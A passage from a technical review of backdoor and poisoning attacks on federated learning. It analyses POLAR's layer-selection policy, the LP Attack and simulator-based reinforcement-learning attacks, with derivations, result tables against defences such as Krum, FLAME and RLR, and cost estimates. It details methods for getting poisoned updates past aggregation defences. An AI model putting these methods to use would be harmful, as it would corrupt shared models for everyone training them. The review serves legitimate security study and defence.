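According to the abstract, the attack reduces accuracy to around 10% on three datasets under various aggregation rules and outperforms existing methods. For a dataset with ten classes, that is no better than random guessing. The 2022 attack got that far under Krum but not under the median with clipping, so a uniform 10% could be a large improvement. The abstract does not name the datasets or the rules, however, and gives no figures for the share of malicious clients, the number of adaptation steps or the run time. The share is especially important. With four malicious updates among ten, Krum has no guarantee to begin with, and a collapse would be less surprising. (Yu and colleagues consider both this attack and the backdoor attack too expensive to be practical.)

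The abstract also leaves unclear how much the attackers know when they adapt. If they know the server's rule, they can adapt in the simulator, and meta-learning only saves them from training a new policy for each rule. If they don't, they have to adapt from real feedback, which would be progress on the open problem described by Li, Wu and colleagues. The strongest test would use a rule that was absent from meta-training. Another useful comparison would keep the per-layer coefficients but drop meta-learning, since the larger set of actions alone might account for much of the gain.

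Two attacks from 2026 remove other assumptions. The planning attack of Liu and colleagues does not require knowledge of the server's trust rule. It is probably the closest to the live adaptation that Li, Wu and colleagues called for, although it is untargeted. In *XFED*, the malicious clients do not collude, whereas the simulator attacks of 2022 and 2023 depend on collusion to build the simulator and to apply the policy.

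## Policy gradients during live training: the POLAR attack

POLAR, a backdoor attack by Yu and colleagues, learns its policy during the real training run, unlike the simulator attacks. A malicious client trains a backdoored model in the ordinary way, and the policy decides only which layers of that model to submit. The attack needs no simulated server or reconstructed data.

### A few layers carry most of a backdoor

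POLAR builds on a finding by Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*. They trained a five-layer network on clean images, trained a copy further on images with a trigger, and swapped layers between the two. Putting clean layers into the backdoored model, one at a time, affected the backdoor only when they replaced the weights of one fully connected layer. Copying the backdoored model's weights for that layer into the clean model was enough to make the backdoor work there.

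Zhuang and colleagues call such layers backdoor-critical. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, about 9% of the layers were critical when the trigger was a simple pixel pattern, and these layers tended to lie near the output. The share was 41% for a trigger that a generative network varies from image to image, and 7% for a photo filter.

Like the per-layer coefficients of Zhou and colleagues, this helps an attacker because Krum and similar rules use only the total distance. If a backdoored model differs from a clean one by 1 in each of 20 layers, submitting the clean model with two layers replaced by backdoored ones cuts the distance from $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$.

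A small change is not enough by itself, however. In one test against FLAME, Zhuang and colleagues poisoned the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers. The server accepted 98.5% of these updates, but on VGG19, a larger image classifier, the backdoor worked on only 3.36% of triggered inputs, compared with 83.86% when they poisoned the critical layers.

Their LP Attack (for "layer-wise poisoning") finds the critical layers by a fixed procedure:

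1. The malicious client trains a clean model and a backdoored model from the current global model.
2. It replaces one layer at a time in the backdoored model with the clean version, and ranks the layers by how much the backdoor success rate drops.
3. It moves layers from the backdoored model into the clean one in that order, until the clean model reaches 95% of the backdoored model's success rate.
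4. It imitates the server's selection, using the malicious clients' own clean models as stand-ins for honest ones. If the imitation rejects the update, the client removes layers until it passes.

The ranking in step 2 can be misleading because it tests layers one at a time. If either of two layers can carry the backdoor alone, replacing just one does not lower the success rate. Both layers therefore end up at the bottom of the ranking, and the attack adds less useful layers first. Yu and colleagues report that the LP Attack's selection fluctuates a lot between rounds and sometimes includes far too many layers.

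Testing every combination of layers would avoid the problem, but ResNet-18 has 62 layers by Zhuang and colleagues' count, so there are about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ combinations. POLAR instead samples a few hundred combinations per round and learns from their scores.

### One logit per layer

The policy consists of one number for each layer $l$, the logit $\theta_l$. The probability of selecting the layer is

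$$p_l = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_l}}$$

and the policy decides on each layer independently. In every round in which it takes part, the malicious client trains a clean model and a fully backdoored model $W_M$, just as in the LP Attack. It then repeats the following step ten times:

- It draws $K = 50$ selections from the policy. $S_{k,l}$ is 1 if selection $k$ includes layer $l$, and 0 if not.
- For each selection, it puts the chosen backdoored layers into the clean model and measures the backdoor success rate $B(S_k)$ of the result.
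- It computes the reward $r_k = B(S_k) - B(W_M)$.
- It adjusts the logits.

After the last step, the client takes every layer whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold and sends the resulting model to the server. According to the description in Yu and colleagues, the next round's search begins with the final logits of this one. (The paper is not consistent on the details. The text sets the first logits to 0, which gives each layer a 50% chance. The pseudocode sets them to 0.5, or about 62%, and does not show the carry-over.)

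The adjustment is a gradient step on the loss

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \sum_{l} \log P(S_{k,l}) + \lambda \sum_{l} \log p_l$$

The first term is REINFORCE for a single decision, and the second is a penalty with weight $\lambda$ on layers that the policy is likely to select. To get the update for one layer, write

$$\log P(S_{k,l}) = S_{k,l}\log p_l + (1 - S_{k,l})\log(1 - p_l)$$

The derivative of $\log p_l$ with respect to $\theta_l$ is $1 - p_l$, and the derivative of $\log(1 - p_l)$ is $-p_l$. The whole expression therefore has derivative

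$$S_{k,l}(1 - p_l) - (1 - S_{k,l})\,p_l = S_{k,l} - p_l$$

With $\eta$ now standing for the policy's learning rate, a step against the gradient of $L$ changes the logit by

$$\Delta\theta_l = \eta\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\,(S_{k,l} - p_l) - \lambda(1 - p_l)\right]$$

The logit rises if selections that include the layer outscore those that leave it out by enough to outweigh the penalty. *Sample Reuse via Importance Sampling in Information Geometric Optimization* (2018) describes population-based incremental learning, an older method for searching over bit strings that also uses the factor "sample minus probability". That method changes the probabilities directly, whereas POLAR changes the logits.

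How large the difference must be follows from the average update. Let $D_l$ be the expected reward of selections that include layer $l$ minus the expected reward of those that do not. The average of $r_k(S_{k,l} - p_l)$ is $p_l(1-p_l)D_l$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_l] = \eta\,(1 - p_l)\,(K p_l D_l - \lambda)$$

On average, the logit rises only if $p_l D_l > \lambda/K$. Yu and colleagues use $\lambda = 10$ and $K = 50$, so $p_l D_l$ must exceed 0.2. They do not say whether the reward measures success rates on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, a layer whose probability starts at 50% must add more than 40 percentage points to the success rate for its logit to rise on average. A layer whose probability has fallen below 20% can recover only by chance, because $D_l$ is at most 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, the penalty would hardly matter.

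The penalty formula pushes the policy toward selecting no layers, although Yu and colleagues write that it also prevents this. The penalty only lowers the logits, and it lowers them most for layers with a low probability, so only the reward keeps any layer in the selection.

The search in each round resembles a one-step problem, although the paper presents the attack as a Markov decision process. The reward does not depend on later rounds, there is no discounted return, and the probabilities depend only on the logits. POLAR therefore does not plan for later rounds, although it carries over what it learned about the layers in earlier ones.

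Because the policy draws each layer independently, it also cannot represent a rule such as "both of these layers or neither". It can still take account of how layers interact, because each reward belongs to a whole selection. In the earlier example, either of two layers can carry the backdoor alone. While the policy selects each about half the time, both have a sizeable $D_l$. If it then happens to select the first more often, the second adds less and less, and the penalty eventually removes it. The LP Attack, which ranks layers one at a time, would have undervalued both.

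### Three layers and four samples

Suppose that a model has three layers, all with a logit of 0, and that the fully backdoored model has a success rate of 0.95. The malicious client draws four selections:

| Selection | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Success rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 0.15 | −0.80 |
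| 4 | no | no | no | 0.05 | −0.90 |

Each $S_{k,l} - p_l$ is either 0.5 or −0.5. For layer 3, the sum over the rewards is

$$0.5 \times (-0.05 - 0.20 + 0.80 + 0.90) = 0.725$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty subtracts $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ from every layer. The example uses a learning rate of 1 so that the changes are easy to see.

| Layer | Reward term | Penalty | Change in logit | New probability |
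|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.2 | −0.075 | 48% |
| 2 | −0.025 | −0.2 | −0.225 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.725 | −0.2 | 0.525 | 63% |

The logit of layer 3 rises even though every reward is negative, because the selections without it earned much lower rewards. Layer 1 helps the backdoor by 12.5 percentage points on average, less than the 20 points needed to break even here, so its logit falls. If this pattern continues, the policy will settle on layer 3 alone.

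### Whether POLAR learns from the server

In Yu and colleagues' formulas and pseudocode, the client computes every reward before it sends anything, although they describe the reward as real-time feedback from the aggregation process. $B(S_k)$ is the success rate of a candidate the client has assembled locally, and $B(W_M)$ is that of another local model. The reward is therefore a local score, one of the three kinds of feedback described earlier. Yu and colleagues do measure how often the server accepts malicious updates, but only to evaluate the attack afterwards.

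The server's decision affects the policy only through the next global model, from which the client trains its next pair of models. This indirect signal is likely to make the policy select fewer layers after the server accepts an update, rather than after a rejection for selecting too many. If Multi-Krum rejects an update because it contains too many backdoored layers, the next global model has no backdoor. The critical layers are then as valuable as before, so the policy does not learn to select fewer of them. If the server instead accepts the update and the backdoor takes hold, even the client's clean model may respond to the trigger, because it starts from the global model. If all the success rates in the example then lay between 0.85 and 0.95, no layer could add more than 10 points, and the penalty would push every logit down, so the policy would select fewer layers.

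POLAR thus disguises its updates in the same way against every defence, by changing only a few layers, and the fixed penalty controls how few. It does not learn what a particular defence accepts, so two servers with different aggregation rules would receive the same kind of update as long as their global models were similar.

Several attacks adapt more directly without reinforcement learning. The LP Attack simulates the server's rule, or a strict distance-based rule if the server does not filter, and tests its candidate against it. 3DFed, as Wan and colleagues describe it, checks whether the server accepted its models. The attack in *Bypassing Krum* (2026) builds the selection rule of Krum and Multi-Krum into its optimisation objective, so the attacker must know that the server uses one of them.

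The attacker can calculate a local score in any round, as often as it likes, without knowing the defence. This makes live learning feasible, because ten steps of 50 candidates give 500 rewards per round, while feedback from the server would give at most one.

A disguise that does not adapt to the defence also gives the defender a stable pattern to look for. In *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), the server finds the five layers in which the clients' updates disagree most about direction, and clusters the clients on those layers alone so that the many unchanged layers do not dilute the signal. Applying Multi-Krum to each layer separately is less effective. When Zhuang and colleagues tried this on non-IID CIFAR-10, the LP Attack still succeeded on 52.39% of triggered inputs with ResNet-18 and 64.33% with VGG19. The critical layer at the end of the network stood out clearly, but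 the critical convolutional layers did not.

### Results against six defences

The experiments use 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server samples ten clients per round for 200 rounds. The data are non-IID ($q = 0.5$), and the trigger is a five-by-five-pixel square in the corner of the image. By default, each round includes one malicious client, so the policy gets feedback every round. In the FLDetector experiments, all clients take part in every round, and training lasts 500 rounds.

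The table gives the backdoor success rate in per cent, averaged over the last ten rounds and over five runs. ResNet-18 and VGG19 classify CIFAR-10 images, and the small five-layer network classifies Fashion-MNIST.

| Defence | ResNet-18, LP Attack | ResNet-18, POLAR | VGG19, LP Attack | VGG19, POLAR | Small network, LP Attack | Small network, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 90.21 | 90.65 | 89.44 | 91.37 | 80.70 | 94.82 |
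| FLARE | 59.90 | 73.63 | 65.04 | 74.65 | 76.30 | 92.44 |
| FLDetector | 97.01 | 96.36 | 85.05 | 87.90 | 95.99 | 97.08 |
| FLTrust | 84.30 | 88.20 | 62.14 | 77.51 | 77.67 | 82.84 |
| FLAME | 93.03 | 92.71 | 59.60 | 75.80 | 75.74 | 78.56 |
| RLR | 80.64 | 90.55 | 67.32 | 89.23 | 0.03 | 11.55 |
| Multi-Krum | 87.94 | 91.24 | 41.48 | 83.43 | 77.85 | 76.73 |

POLAR beats the LP Attack in 15 of the 18 cases with a defence. On ResNet-18 it is slightly behind under FLAME and FLDetector, where both attacks succeed more than 90% of the time. Its largest gains are on VGG19, but under FLAME the model's ordinary accuracy fell to 51.75% with POLAR, compared with 63.45% with the LP Attack. A model that is clearly worse at its main task is more likely to arouse suspicion.

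Yu and colleagues also tested BadNets, which trains on triggered images and submits the whole model. It fails almost completely against Multi-Krum and FLAME, but does slightly better than POLAR under FLTrust on ResNet-18 (89.43%) and under RLR on the small network (16.33%).

POLAR was also more consistent under FLTrust. On ResNet-18, the LP Attack's average of 84.30% had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so it probably failed in some runs. POLAR's standard deviation was under 3 points.

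The result for RLR on Fashion-MNIST shows a limit to what an attacker can achieve by choosing layers. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* has the server add up the signs of the clients' changes to each parameter. If the total is below a threshold, the server reverses the learning rate for that parameter, so the model moves away from the average of the updates. With ten clients and the threshold of 4 used here, at least seven clients must agree on the direction of a change. A lone malicious client therefore needs at least six of the nine honest clients to change the parameter in the same direction it does, or the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction for the backdoor.

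A policy that can only include or leave out layers cannot counter this reversal. Zhuang and colleagues designed a second attack to do so, the LF (layer-wise flipping) Attack, which reverses the changes to the critical layers in advance so that the server's reversal restores them. It reached 66.12% on the same dataset, but less than 1% on ResNet-18 and VGG19, where RLR did not reverse the relevant parameters. Yu and colleagues do not include this attack in their comparison. POLAR's 11.55% is barely above 10%, the threshold below which Zhuang and colleagues count an attack on a ten-class dataset as failed.

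### How strong the comparison is

The POLAR paper's abstract reports an advantage of up to 40%, which matches the 42-point gap under Multi-Krum on VGG19. Most of that gap depends on a weak result for the LP Attack. Zhuang and colleagues had reported a much better result for nearly the same set-up, and Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) obtained a third figure in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*. This third figure is from their best run, while the other numbers in the table are averages over five runs.

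| Non-IID CIFAR-10 | LP Attack, original paper | LP Attack, 2026 comparison | LP Attack, POLAR paper | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, Multi-Krum | 75.93 | 56.81 | 41.48 | 83.43 |
| VGG19, RLR | 89.24 | – | 67.32 | 89.23 |
| ResNet-18, Multi-Krum | 90.12 | 84.16 | 87.94 | 91.24 |
| ResNet-18, RLR | 82.14 | – | 80.64 | 90.55 |

Against the original figures, POLAR's lead under Multi-Krum shrinks to 7.5 points on VGG19 and about 1 point on ResNet-18, and its lead under RLR on VGG19 disappears. POLAR keeps its advantage under RLR on ResNet-18, at 8 to 10 points, and under FLAME on VGG19, where the original paper reports 60.72% for the LP Attack.

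The acceptance rates differ even more. Under Multi-Krum with non-IID data, the server accepted 91% of the LP Attack's updates on VGG19 and 93% on ResNet-18 in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, but 39% and 68% in Yu and colleagues'. The original attack's high acceptance is largely due to its imitating the server's selection and filling the unpoisoned layers with the average of the malicious clients' clean models, which puts the update near the centre of the honest ones. Without these two refinements, Zhuang and colleagues found that the acceptance rate on ResNet-18 was 51.8%. Yu and colleagues may have reproduced the refinements only in part.

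POLAR's acceptance rates under Multi-Krum were 49% on VGG19, 75% on ResNet-18 and 99% on the small network. (A second table in the paper gives 69% for ResNet-18, about the same as the LP Attack's rate.) The server keeps four of the ten updates in this set-up, so it accepts an average client 40% of the time. On VGG19, the malicious client was therefore only a little more likely to be accepted than an honest one.

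The 99% acceptance rate is harder to explain. An honest update passes 40% of the time, and adding backdoored layers to one should not normally bring it closer to the others. An averaging step like the LP Attack's could bring it closer, but Yu and colleagues do not describe one. They also report acceptance rates under RLR, such as 93% on ResNet-18, which are difficult to interpret because RLR never rejects a client.

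The attack may not need reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues also searched exhaustively over all pairs of layers on ResNet-18. With non-IID data, the best pairs gave a success rate of 91.16% under RLR and 87.29% under Multi-Krum, against 90.55% and 91.24% for POLAR. Two well-chosen layers are evidently enough, and an exhaustive search can find them, though it takes longer.

Improving how an attack inserts layers can matter as much as improving how it chooses them. The attack of Foroughi and colleagues picks layers with a procedure like the LP Attack's, then trains the inserted layers for a while with the rest of the model frozen, so that they fit together. Its best runs reached 92.01% under Multi-Krum on ResNet-18 and 88.08% on VGG19, somewhat above POLAR's averages.

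Foroughi and colleagues also found that the critical layers stay largely the same throughout training, so the attacker can look for them only occasionally. This supports carrying the logits over from one round to the next, but also limits how much a policy can gain by adapting continually. The first round is too early to identify the layers, though. When Zhuang and colleagues reused the layers identified in that round throughout training, the success rate was only 37.9%, even without a defence.

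### The penalty and the number of samples

Yu and colleagues varied the two main settings on ResNet-18 under RLR. The first table shows the effect of the penalty weight with 50 samples.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Average success rate | Acceptance rate | Layers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.24% | 88% | 8 |
| 5 | 85.58% | 89% | 8 |
| 10 | 90.55% | 93% | 5 |
| 20 | 37.75% | 97% | 5 |

Without the penalty, the policy maximises only the local candidate's success rate, yet the backdoor in the global model is weaker than with $\lambda = 10$. The local score therefore predicts the result after aggregation imperfectly. The number of layers does not explain all the differences, since the policy selected five at both $\lambda = 10$ and $\lambda = 20$. At $\lambda = 20$, it presumably dropped a critical layer and kept a less useful one.

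The second table shows the effect of the number of samples with $\lambda = 10$.

| Samples $K$ | Average success rate | Acceptance rate | Layers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.94% | 69% | 7 |
| 25 | 46.90% | 74% | 6 |
| 50 | 90.55% | 93% | 5 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results with few samples to unreliable gradients, the weakness of REINFORCE described earlier.

Suppose, for example, that each layer has a 50% probability of being included, that the rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that including a certain layer raises the reward by 0.3. Without the penalty, each sample contributes $r_k(S_{k,l} - 0.5)$ to that layer's update. This contribution has a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a single sample gives little information about whether the layer is useful. Over $K$ samples, the mean of the total grows in proportion to $K$,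 but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. Under a normal approximation, the layer's logit moves in the wrong direction in about 20% of steps with ten samples, 9% with 25 and 3% with 50.

The choice of baseline, here the success rate of the fully backdoored model, adds to the noise. *PACER* (2026), a paper on inferring causal graphs, gives the general formula for the variance. In POLAR's notation, with a baseline $b$ and $G$ for the gradient of the log-probability of a selection, the variance per sample is

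$$\mathbb{E}\left[(B(S) - b)^2\,\|G\|^2\right] - \|\nabla J\|^2$$

where $J$ is the expected success rate. The variance is large when $b$ is far from typical values of $B(S)$. Few selections do better than the fully backdoored model, so this baseline lies near the top of the range, and in the early rounds most candidates fall well short of it.

A larger reward term, as well as lower noise, may explain the jump from 31.94% to 90.55%. The update sums the rewards instead of averaging them, so going from 10 samples to 50 makes the reward term about five times as large. The policy then learns faster, and the penalty, which stays the same, counts for about a fifth as much relative to the reward.

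With ten samples, $\lambda/K$ equals 1, so on a reward scale from 0 to 1 no layer's logit could rise on average, however useful the layer. The policy should then have abandoned every layer, but it ended with seven, which suggests a scale from 0 to 100. On that scale, doubling $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 should make almost no difference, but in the experiment it cut the success rate from 90.55% to 37.75%. Neither scale makes the published formula fit both tables, so the implementation may differ from the formula.

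The headline result of 90.55% under RLR also comes from the best setting in each table. An attacker in a real training job gets one attempt and cannot compare four penalties first, and a poor choice can cut the success rate by more than half. However, Yu and colleagues used the same settings for all six defences and all three networks, and the attack succeeded on more than 70% of triggered inputs in every case except RLR on Fashion-MNIST.

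## What the attacks cost to run

Before a learned attack, the attackers may have to estimate the honest clients' data and train a policy, and each of these can take hours. During the attack, they have to compute every malicious update before the round closes. They also use up real training rounds, either by waiting while they prepare or by sending weak updates while they learn.

The 2022 attack of Li, Sun and Zheng requires all of this work. The backdoor attack of Li, Wu and colleagues does not need to estimate anyone's data, because its simulator uses only the attackers' own examples. POLAR needs no preparation, but it repeats its search for layers in every round in which the attackers take part.

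### Preparation on a single GPU

Li, Sun and Zheng give the most detailed timings. They ran everything on one Nvidia P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, which need only small networks, reconstructing a batch of 32 images took 10,000 iterations of the search, or about 100 seconds. The 50 batches therefore took less than two hours.

Policy training was capped at eight hours, which was enough for 80,000 simulated rounds against Krum and 40,000 against the clipped median, where the policy could choose up to 50 local search steps instead of 20. If training used the full eight hours, each round took 0.36 seconds for Krum and 0.72 seconds for the clipped median. The honest clients account for little of this, since simulating a round with ten clients took only about 0.05 seconds. The rest was presumably spent on the attackers' local search, computing the reward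 and policy updates.

The table gives the time to compute one round's attack against the clipped median. The whole-run figures are that time multiplied by the expected number of rounds with a malicious client. That number is about 905 of the 1,000 rounds, or 815 for the learned attack because it starts at round 100.

| Attack | MNIST, per round | MNIST, whole run | CIFAR-10, per round | CIFAR-10, whole run |
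|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPM | 0.25 s | 4 minutes | 2.5 s | 38 minutes |
| EB | 0.5 s | 8 minutes | 5.5 s | 1.4 hours |
| LMP | 7.7 s | 1.9 hours | 30 s | 7.5 hours |
| Learned | 5.8 s | 1.3 hours, plus up to 10 hours of preparation | 6 s | 1.4 hours, plus about 20 hours of preparation |

Once the policy has been trained, the learned attack takes less time to run than LMP, which solves a new optimisation problem in every round. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) also reports that, among attacks that involve no learning, LMP and others that use optimisation to get past a defence took the most time, while IPM and similar statistical attacks took less. The times for IPM and LMP do not include obtaining the honest clients' updates, which the experiments supplied. Against Krum, the policy can set the last two layers of the update directly, which removes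 the local search and cuts the time to 0.5 seconds.

The reported training time is shorter than the attack timings imply. When the simulated server samples an attacker, the round includes a malicious update, so it should take at least as long as computing that update in the real run. At 5.8 seconds per attack, training against the clipped median would have taken about 58 hours instead of eight. Li, Sun and Zheng do not explain the gap. The policy may have tried shorter searches during training than it eventually used, or the two measurements may cover different work. Either way, the eight-hour figure is a poor basis for predicting training time in another set-up.

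### The 72-second round

The number of real rounds that preparation uses up depends on how long a round lasts. Li, Sun and Zheng assumed 72 seconds, at which eight hours of training corresponds to 400 rounds and a job of 1,000 rounds lasts 20 hours. The conversion is a simple division:

$$\text{rounds used} = \frac{\text{preparation time}}{\text{length of a round}}$$

| Length of a round | 2 hours of reconstruction | 8 hours of training | 20 hours of training | Length of a 1,000-round job |
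|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 720 rounds | 2,880 rounds | 7,200 rounds | 2.8 hours |
| 1 minute | 120 rounds | 480 rounds | 1,200 rounds | 16.7 hours |
| 72 seconds | 100 rounds | 400 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 20 hours |
| 10 minutes | 12 rounds | 48 rounds | 120 rounds | 6.9 days |

With ten-second rounds, the job would end long before the policy finished training, and reconstruction alone would take up most of the job. The attackers could still use an unfinished policy, as they do between rounds 100 and 400 of the standard experiment, but only for the last 280 rounds.

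Li, Sun and Zheng say that servers typically wait between one and ten minutes for clients to respond. The cross-device figures in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggest similar round lengths, since 10,000 rounds over ten days average 86 seconds each. Assuming 72 seconds per round is therefore reasonable for such jobs. The assumption is less reliable when a few well-connected institutions train a small model, because their rounds could be much shorter.

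Longer rounds give the attackers more time to train but fewer global models to learn from. In two hours of ten-minute rounds, they would see at most 12 new ones. They can reconstruct several batches from one gradient, as Li, Sun and Zheng did, but 50 batches reconstructed from 12 gradients would probably reflect less of the variety in the clients' data.

### CIFAR-10 and the missing 18 hours

For CIFAR-10, the experiment used the much larger ResNet-18 network, and policy training alone took about 20 hours, as long as the entire federated job at 72 seconds per round. But the attack began at round 100, two hours into the job.

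These figures can be reconciled if the attackers trained the policy before the job started, had hardware ten times as fast, or started attacking with a policy that had completed only a tenth of its training. Li, Sun and Zheng do not say which, but they expect more powerful machines and parallel simulation to shorten the training considerably.

The CIFAR-10 attackers could plausibly have trained their policy in advance, because they used only their own images and did not have to wait for global models in order to reconstruct data. They would still have needed to know the network, the aggregation rule and the server's settings beforehand. The drop to 9.52% accuracy under Krum is evidence that a trained policy works on a larger network. It is not evidence that attackers with one P100 could have trained the policy in time, unless the policy was effective after two hours of training.

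The experiment on the 28-parameter network has the same problem on a smaller scale. Training took 8,000 simulated rounds, which fitted into the time of ten real rounds, or 12 minutes, but the attack started in the first round.

### Counting POLAR's evaluations

POLAR and the LP Attack spend most of their search time measuring the backdoor success rate of candidate models. Let $E$ now be the time to evaluate one candidate on all the malicious client's validation images, and let $N$ be the number of layers.

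The LP Attack needs $N$ evaluations to rank the layers, and one more each time it adds a layer to the clean model. If it stops after $l$ layers, the total is $(N + l)E$. Since $l$ cannot exceed $N$, the cost is of order

$$O(N \cdot E)$$

Yu and colleagues leave the evaluations of the second stage out of their count, but this does not change the order.

POLAR takes $T$ steps in each round and draws $K$ selections per step. For each selection, it makes $N$ random draws, copies $l$ layers and evaluates the candidate, so the total is of order $K \cdot T \cdot (N + l + E)$. The draws and copies take very little time compared with the evaluation, which leaves

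$$O(K \cdot T \cdot E)$$

With $K = 50$ and $T = 10$, POLAR runs 500 evaluations per malicious client per round. The LP Attack needs about 70 for ResNet-18, which has 62 layers by the count of Zhuang and colleagues, so POLAR runs roughly seven times as many. Testing all pairs of layers takes 1,891 evaluations.

Yu and colleagues describe both methods as linear, but the number of evaluations in POLAR's formula does not depend on the number of layers. The formula probably underestimates the evaluations POLAR needs for large networks. With more layers, the effect of each one is harder to pick out from the noise, so the policy would probably need more samples or more steps. It is therefore probably misleading to conclude from the formula that POLAR needs fewer evaluations than the other method above about 500 layers. Yu and colleagues did not test any network that large.

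The formula also cannot predict how well the attack works. Yu and colleagues varied the number of samples in one experiment and the number of steps in another, both on ResNet-18 under RLR. Some of their settings use the same number of evaluations but have very different backdoor success rates:

| Evaluations per round | Fewer samples, 10 steps | 50 samples, fewer steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.94% | 66.16% |
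| 250 | 46.90% | 85.65% |
| 500 | 90.55% | 90.55% |

Stopping the search early does less harm than using fewer samples, probably because each round's search starts from the previous round's logits, so later rounds can make up for the skipped steps. Using fewer samples makes every step noisier.

### POLAR's run times

Yu and colleagues report run times in two tables that disagree. POLAR takes 326.53 seconds and the LP Attack 287.89 in the first table, but 126.53 and 87.89 in the second, although the success rates are the same. Both times differ by exactly 200 seconds, so one table may include some fixed work that the other leaves out, or it may contain a typing error. POLAR takes 13% longer than the LP Attack by the first table and 44% longer by the second.

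They also don't clearly state what work the times cover. The times are unlikely to cover a full job of 200 rounds, because 126.53 seconds would leave only about 0.6 seconds per round to train two models and evaluate 500 candidates. They could cover one round or several.

The second table also shows how POLAR performs with fewer steps and with more local training by the malicious client. All the results are for ResNet-18 under RLR.

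| Attack | Steps | Local epochs | Time (s) | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | – | 2 | 58.58 | 59.78% |
| LP Attack | – | 2 | 87.89 | 80.64% |
| POLAR | 2 | 2 | 54.20 | 66.16% |
| POLAR | 5 | 2 | 78.31 | 85.65% |
| POLAR | 10 | 2 | 126.53 | 90.55% |
| POLAR | 2 | 4 | 107.93 | 82.00% |
| POLAR | 5 | 4 | 161.59 | 89.09% |
| POLAR | 2 | 6 | 140.64 | 88.89% |
| POLAR | 5 | 6 | 197.53 | 89.22% |

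With two local epochs, each step adds 8 to 10 seconds, which is consistent with a search time proportional to $T$. At the default of ten steps, the search therefore accounts for about 70% of the time. With five steps, POLAR is faster and more successful than the LP Attack.

Small differences in this table may not mean much. Both BadNets and POLAR train a backdoored model, but POLAR also trains a clean model and evaluates 100 candidates in its search for layers, even when it takes only two steps. POLAR should therefore be slower, but in the table it finishes 4 seconds sooner. Yu and colleagues used two kinds of GPU, an RTX 4090 and a partitioned A100, so they may have timed the attacks on different machines.

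The paper concludes that extra local training can make up for fewer steps. This holds for the best success rate in any of the last ten rounds, which was 95.40% with five steps and four epochs, compared with 93.30% at the default, but not for the average success rate. Three of the four settings with extra epochs took longer than the default and had a lower average. The fourth, with two steps and four epochs, was slower and less successful than five steps with two epochs.

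Extra local training is more useful when the attacker can act less often. Yu and colleagues let the malicious client take part only every second or third round, and varied its local training from two to six epochs. Under FLAME, attack success jumped at four epochs when the client attacked every second round, and at five epochs when it attacked every third. Under RLR, it rose gradually to nearly the level reached by attacking every round. An attacker can therefore make up for missed rounds, to some extent, by doing more computation on its own machine.

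Enumerating all pairs of layers took 789.04 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as POLAR in the same table, with similar success rates. That saving depends on the attacker searching again in every round. Zhuang and colleagues say such repeated searches take a lot of computation, and suggest identifying the critical layers less often, for example every five rounds, depending on what the attacker's device can handle. At that interval, enumerating all the pairs would average about 380 evaluations per round, compared with POLAR's 500. Since the critical layers change little during training, reinforcement learning may not save any computation here.

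### Are the simulator attacks too expensive?

Yu and colleagues argue that earlier reinforcement learning attacks require too much computation to be applicable in federated learning. They name two, the backdoor attack of Li, Wu and colleagues and the meta-reinforcement learning attack of Zhou and colleagues. But they did not run either, and they compared POLAR only with BadNets and the LP Attack.

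Li, Wu and colleagues report 80,000 training steps on a P100 but no run time. Training would take 8 to 16 hours if each step took 0.36 to 0.72 seconds, as in the 2022 attack. It could take longer because each step may also apply a post-training defence to the model. Zhou and colleagues give no times in their abstract. Their attack probably takes the most compute of the three simulator attacks, because the attackers have to train a generative network as well as a policy that can adapt to several rules.

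POLAR's total may not be smaller. With one malicious client in each of 200 rounds, it evaluates 100,000 candidates over the job. If the 126.53 seconds are for one round, the attack takes about seven hours over all 200 rounds, on GPUs much newer than the P100. If they cover several rounds, the total is proportionally lower.

The clearer difference is when the attackers do the work. In the attack by Li, Wu and colleagues, they can build the simulator and train the policy before the federated job starts, so training uses up none of the real rounds. The leader also trains a single policy for all malicious clients, whereas every POLAR client runs its own search. Training offline delays the attack less, but the attackers still have to do the work, and they may have to repeat it if the server changes its aggregation rule.

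POLAR needs no simulator and no knowledge of the defence, so it can start immediately, but it must do all its computation between receiving the global model and the server's deadline. A trained policy, by contrast, needs about 6 seconds in that interval, which fits easily into a 72-second round. If POLAR's times are for one round, its default setting and its five-step version would both miss the deadline, and only the two-step version would fit. The search would take even longer on a phone.

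Yu and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest when the job is short or the attackers learn its details only when it begins, and weak when they know the set-up in advance and have a day to prepare.

### What the extra computation buys

In Li, Sun and Zheng's own tests, their learned attack did more damage than its rivals. A separate group, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), ran the same attack while developing a defence in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*. They used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and measured accuracy after 500 rounds. The table compares the learned attack with whichever of EB, IPM and LMP did the most damage. It gives the global model's accuracy in per cent, so lower is better for the attacker. The MNIST data are non-IID.

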